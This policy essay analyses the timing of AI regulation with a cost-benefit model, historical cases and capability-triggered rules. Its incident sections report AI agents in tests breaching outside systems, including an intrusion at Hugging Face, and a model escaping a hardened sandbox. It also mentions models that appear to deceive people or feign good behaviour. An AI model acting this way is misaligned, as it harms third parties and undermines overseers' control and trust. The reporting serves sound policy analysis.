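Suppose there is a 2% chance of a harm that would cost £100bn. Early rules would avoid half of that cost, and late rules would avoid a fifth. The expected benefit of acting early rather than late is then 0.02 × £100bn × (0.5 − 0.2), or £0.6bn. These figures are invented, and the table shows how changing one of them affects the benefit.

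| Change | Benefit of acting early |
|---|---|
| None | £0.6bn |
| p falls to 0.5% | £0.15bn |
| p rises to 10% | £3bn |
| H falls to £20bn | £0.12bn |
| H rises to £1,000bn | £6bn |
| r falls to 0.25 | £0.1bn |
| r rises to 0.8 | £1.2bn |
| s falls to 0 | £1bn |
| s rises to 0.45 | £0.1bn |

If early rules cost an extra £0.5bn, they are worth having by only £0.1bn in the original case, and not at all if p falls below about 1.7%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an AI disaster from a 2% chance, so the formula cannot settle the dispute.

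The formula does show where each argument fits. People who stress irreversible harm think s is close to zero, while Sunak's point about ignorance implies that r is low. Those who worry about delayed medicines think C is high. Two people can therefore agree about the chance of a disaster and still disagree about whether to regulate early.

Cheap duties are easier to justify. A duty to report incidents might avoid only five percentage points more of the harm than waiting would, but that is worth £0.1bn in the original case. If the duty cost an extra £20m, the benefit would still far exceed the cost.

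### How better assessment changes the result

A government that can test models well can write better rules. Suppose better tests help officials target the right abilities, so that r rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the benefit of acting early rises to £0.8bn. Suppose too that £0.3bn of the £0.5bn cost came from mistakes, such as holding back harmless models, and that better tests halve this, cutting the total cost to £0.35bn. The net gain from early rules would then be £0.45bn instead of £0.1bn. The extra £350m would cover AISI's planned budget of £60m a year for almost six years.

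Better tests would also improve late rules, because officials would notice the danger sooner and know more when they wrote the law. If s rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the net gain from acting early would fall from £0.45bn to £0.25bn. A government therefore has good reason to build testing capacity even if it intends to wait.

Tests can also help a government decide whether to regulate early. The 2% chance of harm might combine a one-in-five chance that models can cause the harm with a 10% chance that it happens if they can. If models can cause it, early rules bring a benefit of £3bn and cost £0.5bn, for a net gain of £2.5bn. If they can't, the rules waste £0.5bn.

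A government that regulates without knowing whether the danger is real gains £0.1bn on average. With a perfect test, it would regulate only when the danger was real, gaining £2.5bn a fifth of the time, or £0.5bn on average. The test is therefore worth £0.4bn. Even a test that missed a quarter of real dangers and raised a false alarm in a tenth of safe cases would raise the average gain to about £0.34bn. These gains depend on the result arriving while early action is still possible.

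The model puts deaths and money on one scale and leaves out who pays and who suffers. If H is human extinction, almost any rule looks worthwhile however small p is, which gives critics of speculative estimates reason to distrust the calculation. The model also assumes that early rules do at least some good, but r could be negative if the rules drove a developer to a country with weaker safeguards.

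The model also includes only two dates for regulating, early and late. A government could instead start with reporting duties and add stricter ones later, or write strict duties that apply only when an AI model passes a measured threshold. The model includes only one harm, but a regulator set up to deal with cyber-attacks would already have staff, legal powers and access to AI models if some other danger appeared first.

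## What past technologies and the incidents of 2026 show

Governments have faced the same choice about timing with earlier technologies. The United States passed drug laws after people had died, while scientists restricted genetic engineering before anyone was hurt. Critics say that Europe regulated genetically modified crops too heavily and that America regulated the early internet too lightly.

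### American drug law

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for safety, and more than 100 people died after taking it, many of them children. Medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few tests on animals would have revealed the danger. No law required the company to check the medical literature or test the mixture for safety before selling it.

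The FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The agency sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the stock. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress acted within a year partly because it already had a bill to replace the old drug law, stalled since 1933, to which it could add the safety requirement.

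The best-known test of the new law came in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept declaring it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. When a British medical journal reported nerve damage in patients, she asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Kelsey was unusually well prepared. As a student in 1937 she had helped identify the poison in the elixir, and during the Second World War she had found that rabbit fetuses could not break down a drug that adult rabbits could.

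Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where a drug company had given doctors samples as an experiment. In October 1962 Congress tightened the rules on such experiments and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

Supporters of early regulation can cite the deaths of 1937, and supporters of waiting can reply that Congress wrote a good law once it knew what to prevent. But that law protected Americans in 1960 only because the FDA already employed someone who could recognise a weak drug application.

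Scholars mostly argue about the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. His critics answered that the number of new drugs had fallen in other countries too. An official review later found that almost a third of the products approved between 1938 and 1962 lacked proof that they worked. Peltzman's estimate is a serious objection to the 1962 rules on effectiveness, but Kelsey stopped thalidomide using the simpler safety rule of 1938.

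### Genetic engineering before any harm

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments and resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines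 for the laboratories it funded.

Researchers then tested some of the feared mechanisms and found less danger than they had expected. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. American regulators approved the first medicine made with the technology, human insulin, in 1982, so the precautions do not seem to have delayed its benefits for long.

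James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later called the alarm unjustified. The historian Susan Wright argues that the NIH relaxed its rules because of commercial competition and lobbying by scientists as well as new evidence. Others complain that the scientists at Asilomar left out the public and set aside biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was then secretly developing.

Asilomar is encouraging for people who want early rules that officials can loosen later, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. AI regulators lack that advantage because frontier developers pay for their own research.

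### Europe's modified crops

The European Community also regulated genetic engineering early. In 1990 it passed a law requiring a separate risk assessment before anyone released a modified organism into the environment. European governments approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Many voters already distrusted official assurances about food, because in 1996 the British government had admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef.

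The German company BASF applied in 1996 to grow a genetically modified potato for industrial starch. It got permission in 2010 and gave up selling the potato in Europe two years later. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that a European halt in approving genetically modified crops had caused "undue delay". In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and found that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. By 2025, European farmers were still growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, a type of maize.

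The size of the loss is disputed. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. But the gains were larger in developing countries, and much of the benefit came from resistance to insects that do less damage in most of Europe. Many European shoppers also didn't want the food, so farmers might have grown little of it even under a less strict law.

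It is easier to show that the European rules were hard to change. The NIH could revise its guidelines as evidence came in, while European approvals needed the support of governments whose voters opposed the crops. This supports the worry that a precautionary AI law could outlast the reasons for it.

### The early commercial internet

In April 1995 the US government retired the public network that had carried much of the internet's long-distance traffic and left the job to private companies. Legislators already knew about online fraud, pornography and defamation. That year a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

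In February 1996 Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration said that private companies should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Nobody knew then that a few social networks would have billions of users.

The legal scholar Anupam Chander credits these light rules with much of Silicon Valley's success. Danielle Citron, another legal scholar, argues that courts read section 230 so broadly that platforms had little reason to deal with stalking and abuse. Both may well be right. The European Union passed its main law on platforms in 2022 and Britain followed in 2023, more than 25 years after section 230. By then, regulators faced some of the richest companies in the world, roughly as Collingridge would have predicted.

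### Why the cases prove little alone

People choose these cases knowing how they ended. Supporters of an AI law will bring up thalidomide, and opponents will bring up BASF's potato. A fairer test would be to list every technology that looked dangerous in, say, 1970, record how each government treated it, and only then look at the results.

Even that test would miss some of the evidence. If the precautions agreed at Asilomar prevented an epidemic, history would look the same as if there had been no danger. Similarly, people who would have benefited from a drug that was never developed do not know it. The cases are better evidence of mechanisms, such as how having a bill ready speeds up legislation, than of how often early regulation does more good than harm.

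### The AI incidents of 2026

AI models and agents caused some of the 2026 incidents during tests, though nobody had asked them to attack the victims. In other incidents, outside attackers used AI as a tool. The table lists the main cases where the dates and some of the damage are public.

| Incident | Who disclosed it | Known damage | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Access to the main working database | 3 days after it ended; OpenAI took 4 more to find the cause |
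| Anthropic models in tests, from April | Anthropic | Breaches at three organisations; malicious code ran on 15 systems | At least 3 months after the first |
| European Commission, detected 22 October | The Commission, after a press report | Applications offline; names and email addresses stolen | 28 days after detection |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), detected 26 November | The department | Online services offline for days; no evidence of data loss | 1 day after detection |

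OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, both published in August, describe the Hugging Face intrusion, in which METR counted about 700 participating agents. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the intrusion began, so it could not have told a government sooner. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches going back to April, and it reported another in September. Models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems during tests, and agents acted against real people in AISI's own runs in July.

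A breach in Australia gave access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro reported that Narayan, the British minister for AI, warned in October that a similar major attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

These delays matter because no government found the Hugging Face or Anthropic breaches itself. Officials learned what had happened from companies with an interest in how the breaches were described. A duty to report quickly would have helped with Anthropic's breaches if the company knew about them in the spring. It would have helped less with OpenAI's, because OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion before noticing it.

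### How far AI caused the autumn attacks

The DWP attack had the most visible effects in Britain, but AI's part in it is uncertain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street kept to the more cautious wording. The government did not name a suspect or say which agency had made the assessment. It also did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, since hackers used fast automated programs long before they had language models.

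The Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down as a precaution, so its own response to the attack caused part of the disruption. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department said that regular benefits and pensions would arrive as normal and that it would not penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, came back online within the week. State pension and child maintenance accounts followed a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

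The Commission was more definite about AI. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which Politico identified as ARTEX, a Chinese program for testing a network's defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) explains that ARTEX can connect to large language models and direct several AI agents. Regnier first said the investigation had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff. Four days later he confirmed that attackers had stolen the names and email addresses of outsiders from EU Academy, the Union's online learning site (IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026)).

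Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). AI made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This can still do a lot of harm, because a criminal who can make a thousand attempts instead of ten will find more vulnerable systems.

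Attackers can also do serious damage without AI. In early November, hackers warmed supermarket fridges in at least six European countries, spoiling tons of food at a cost of millions. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) says that experts blamed old software and weak passwords, and that there was no evidence that the hackers used AI. The known financial damage was greater than at Hugging Face. Regulating only frontier models would not have protected the supermarkets.

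### Has AI had its salient harm?

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and the DWP kept paying pensions. If a salient harm has to involve deaths or lasting damage to essential services, AI had not caused one by early December 2026.

The incidents changed what some politicians wanted. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face intrusion and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. Wiblin still expects that it will take something at least as shocking to change President Trump's mind or win enough votes to override his veto. In Britain, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a more important issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times.

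Polls show that the American public wanted stricter rules, but they are weaker evidence that the incidents caused this. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said the speed was "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

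In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked adults whether they would support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would and 9% would not. The question mentions slower development but not higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI, so the result may overstate support for a real law. The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had changed little since March, so the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened between the two polls, evidently had little effect on it.

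Public support for more AI regulation rose slightly. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it surveyed also wanted more. The overall share had risen only six points since December 2025, so about 60% had wanted more regulation before any of the 2026 incidents.

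People seem to connect AI with hacking. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. British polling suggests similar distrust. YouGov found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, against 50% for large technology companies in general, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But disliking AI companies doesn't necessarily mean wanting new laws.

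The American polls were all taken before the DWP and Commission attacks were public, so they cannot show what those attacks changed. They suggest that most voters had wanted more regulation for some time, and that the incidents mainly made politicians pay attention. Wiblin estimates that AI was still only perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the November elections.

### Did technical capacity improve the responses?

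Britain, which had the best-funded institute, responded faster in November than it had in the summer. Narayan promised new safeguards on 12 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. After the DWP attack, Burnham took four days to order an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and to announce his Cabinet committee on AI. AISI existed throughout, so its expertise alone cannot explain the difference. An attack on the government's own systems gave ministers a stronger reason to hurry. *UnHerd*'s Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham became "truly exercised" about AI only after both the attack and AISI's letter.

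AISI's research probably improved the quality of the response more than its speed. Without it, Burnham might have treated the attack as an ordinary computer security failure. He had advice on how fast developers were automating their research. This gave him reasons to ask for independent checks even if investigators later found that AI had played little part in the attack.

Good advice about AI did not make the government's own computers secure. Martin reports that in January the government admitted its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years. According to 10 Downing Street, the autumn Budget allocated £500m to testing frontier AI, AI-powered defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers had also used frontier models in two trials that found and fixed more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Fixing old weaknesses protects the public whether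 or not the attacker uses AI.

The United States has capable testers too, including those at CAISI, but they had less influence because the president did not think there was a problem. The administration had halted CAISI's publications in June, and the published investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and responded to them with the voluntary White House accord.

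Australia is a poor test of the effect of government capacity because its safety institute, announced in November 2025, was less than a year old when the Medicare breach became public. The month after announcing the institute, the government decided to rely on existing law instead of the compulsory guardrails it had been considering.

The European Union had the strongest AI law of the four, but the AI Act was of little use in October because it puts duties on the companies that develop models, and the attackers had used a public tool that works with many models. The Commission's cyber specialists were more useful. They warned other organisations about ARTEX on 5 November, but the Commission did not admit that it had been attacked itself until two weeks later. Politico reported a ten-day disruption and an urgent meeting of the Commission's highest crisis body, according to The Paypers' *EU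 Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The Commission notified the European data protection supervisor but told users about the theft through a notice on the EU Academy website, which was closed for rebuilding.

The Commission had confirmed the attack on 26 October, so its slow disclosure was partly a choice. It did eventually describe the kind of tool the attackers had used, which Britain had not done when Burnham blamed AI. Governments help people protect themselves by disclosing an attack quickly, though they may be wrong about the cause if they judge it that early.

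Wiblin advises supporters of regulation to have laws drafted before the next shock, and the drug bill of 1933 supports this advice. The FDA's inspectors and chemists tracked down the poison months before Congress passed the new law, which is evidence for hiring staff early as well.

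## Rules that take effect when a measured threshold is passed

Legislators can pass a law before the next shock, instead of just drafting it, and make its duties begin only when someone measures a stated capability, scale or event. Such a conditional rule is a middle course between regulating now and waiting. People who think dangerous models are decades away can support it because they expect it to impose little burden, as can people who think such models are close and expect the rule to apply soon.

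A conditional rule has four parts: a trigger, somebody to measure it, a duty that follows, and a way to revise or end the rule. For the water-plant model, the trigger might be reaching the mock plant's pumps in more than one attempt in ten. The law would name the body that runs the test. The developer might then have to withhold the model until testers can't get past its safeguards. The law would also specify who may change the one-in-ten figure and when the duty lapses, for example once the water companies have patched their software. The other parts would do very little to constrain a developer that runs its own test and can change the figure.

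### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Ease of measurement | How a company could game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Fairly easy, from the developer's records | Stop just below the line, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Within a year or two |
| Revenue | Very easy, from audited accounts | Put the model in a separate company | Slowly |
| Tested capability | Hard, because it takes access and skilled testers | Test half-heartedly, or report only the best result | Slowly if it describes a harm, quickly if it names one benchmark |
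| Reported incidents | Easy once an incident is public, hard before | Avoid looking, or describe an attack as a fault | Slowly, but the warning may come after the harm |

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold mainly by training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens.

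Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 300 billion × 11 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁵, operations, which is twice the European threshold. Two years later, a rival with better data and methods trains a model with 70 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. The two models do equally well on every test, including the mock water plant, but only the older one is legally presumed to be a systemic risk.

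In this example, training became four times as efficient in two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁴, and to about 6 × 10²³ after two more years at the same rate. It can change the figure without a new statute, but each reduction would bring more small companies and universities under the rules. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, the law will not cover small, capable models but will still cover large ones that are no longer remarkable.

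Computation is still useful for deciding which models to examine, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it, but someone has to test the model to find that out.

Revenue thresholds are useful mainly for sparing small firms. California imposes its most extensive duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500m. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory with rich investors could train a frontier model before selling anything.

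Tested capability is closer than computation to the harm that legislators want to prevent. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities, not by a fixed amount of computation, because the frontier moves. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance.

A developer could manipulate such a test without falsifying anything. Suppose the water-plant model can reach the pumps in 20% of attempts, twice the legal limit. In a test of ten attempts, it would have about a 38% chance of staying within the limit by succeeding no more than once. A developer that ran three such tests and reported only the one with the fewest successes would have about a 76% chance of reporting a result within the limit. If the law required a hundred attempts and counted all of them, the chance would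 fall below 1%.

A rule triggered by incidents doesn't require a forecast of what a model might do, but it works only if companies report incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A trigger based on the number of incidents would also penalise the companies that look hardest for them. It would be better to base the trigger on severity and punish concealment separately.

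### If-then commitments

Companies adopted capability triggers before governments did. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer will delay the model's release or stop developing it.

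Karnofsky's main example is a model that can give advice on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.

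A conclusive test of whether a model has crossed this tripwire would require volunteers to make the weapon, so nobody can run it. Testers can instead give volunteers a harmless germ that is similarly hard to work with, or ask the model questions. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well on them doesn't show that a model is near it. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is close.

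He thought the method suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He also suggested that early promises include an escape clause in case a rival without similar safeguards was about to overtake the company. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He saw them as a way to find out which rules worked, and thought regulators might be able to start turning those rules into law about two years later.

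### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sets out its conditional rules in its Preparedness Framework, which grades how dangerous a model's abilities are. Under the 2023 edition, OpenAI could develop a model further only if the model scored "High" or below once its safeguards were in place. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a less definite rule for a model that reaches the top grade, "Critical". Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new edition, found it better organised but criticised it for generally not stating how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first publicly acknowledges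 the change.

For cyber-attacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

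On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led assessments, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. The announcement also said the safeguards were sufficient for release, which began within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also warned that the safeguards might block customers' legitimate work.

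The threshold evidently had some effect, since OpenAI published an unwelcome finding and delayed a product, but the Hugging Face intrusion explains part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the finding and the intrusion as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Astra was not involved in the intrusion, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical, so the threshold gave no warning of the summer's most serious incident.

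OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it and that the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. Deciding whether that is safe enough means judging risks to the public, and no American law required OpenAI to get anyone else's agreement. In August, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. The revision may be stricter, but a company that can change its rules during an assessment could also weaken them.

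In November OpenAI released a second Critical model to selected customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating now leads to restricted access, whereas the 2023 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might have required the company to halt development if safeguards had not lowered the rating.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, which had implied that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It kept its existing protections against misuse for weapons, but stronger security to stop hostile states from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise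 to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but they had moved slowly. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

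*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another weakness of the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest change was better than a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

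According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always expected such promises to work by leading to regulation. His 2024 essay supports his account, but it does not resolve the complaint of people who say that Anthropic's employees told them the policy was binding.

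Whether a model has passed the threshold for AI research depends heavily on the company's judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, its new policy removed that threshold but kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

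METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Depending on the baseline and the margin of error, that might be just above or just below that threshold, and Anthropic decides whether it has been passed. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did when it delayed its latest model by six weeks in November, but its pledge no longer requires it to.

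Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is still developing, and the thresholds led the company to build better filters. But pressure to weaken a threshold is greatest when a valuable model is about to cross it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a rule written in 2020 might have called for a halt once models appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done this or come close. It says companies should pause as if they had made that promise. Such a rule would have been too vague to enforce, but the argument is a useful reminder that people can get used to behaviour that once alarmed them. A law could reduce the pressure by letting somebody other than the developer revise thresholds and by barring changes to them for a model already under assessment.

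### Disclosure as a first step

Governments that cannot yet measure dangerous capabilities can begin by requiring developers to disclose their thresholds, test results and safeguards, and to report incidents. American state laws and the EU rules already impose some of these duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fitted California's law and the European code.

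Disclosure can provide the evidence needed to set thresholds later. If several developers have to report every time an agent leaves its test environment, officials can learn which abilities and security failures came before the worst cases. They can then base a threshold on those warning signs.

Critics fear that legislators will stop at disclosure. The LessWrong commenter argued that AI safety groups had spent years on tests and conditional promises when they should have asked governments to limit the computing power used in training, because such a limit needs no elaborate testing. A company that already files reports can also tell legislators that existing rules are enough. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for limits on training, so conditional rules could hardly have displaced them. His answer may hold for the years before 2026, but it is a weaker reason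 to stop at disclosure now that voters and politicians are more worried.

Legislators could make stricter rules harder to delay by including them in the original disclosure law. For example, the law might require outside testing after two years, or sooner if an incident exceeded a stated severity, unless legislators voted to cancel the requirement. Opponents would then have to win a vote to stop the testing, whereas under an ordinary disclosure law they only have to prevent a vote to add it.

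### Who measures the trigger

A small office can receive reports and check revenue, but a rule triggered by a model's capabilities has no effect until a competent tester finds that a model has passed the threshold. Developers know their models best and should supply much of the evidence, but they also have the most to lose from such a finding. A public institute is better placed to declare that a model has passed the threshold because it has no product or client to protect.

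Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors may learn more than a government tester with an ordinary account, but the pilot is voluntary and their findings do not trigger any legal duty.

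Under the American executive order of June 2026, the NSA measures whether a model reaches a capability threshold, but developers submit models voluntarily and reaching the threshold creates no binding duty. The European Union imposes binding duties, but it mainly uses the amount of training computation to decide which developers must meet the strictest ones. Neither system yet has a binding duty that is triggered by a public body's capability test.

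A law that did so would have to give the testers a version of the model without safeguards, fix the number of attempts in advance, and say what happens when the result is unclear. In that case, it could apply the duty until further evidence showed that the model was below the threshold. Developers would then gain from clear tests, whereas Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason to leave the question open. But an institute with too few testers would return many unclear results and hold up harmless models, so the burden on developers would depend partly on how well the government had staffed the institute.
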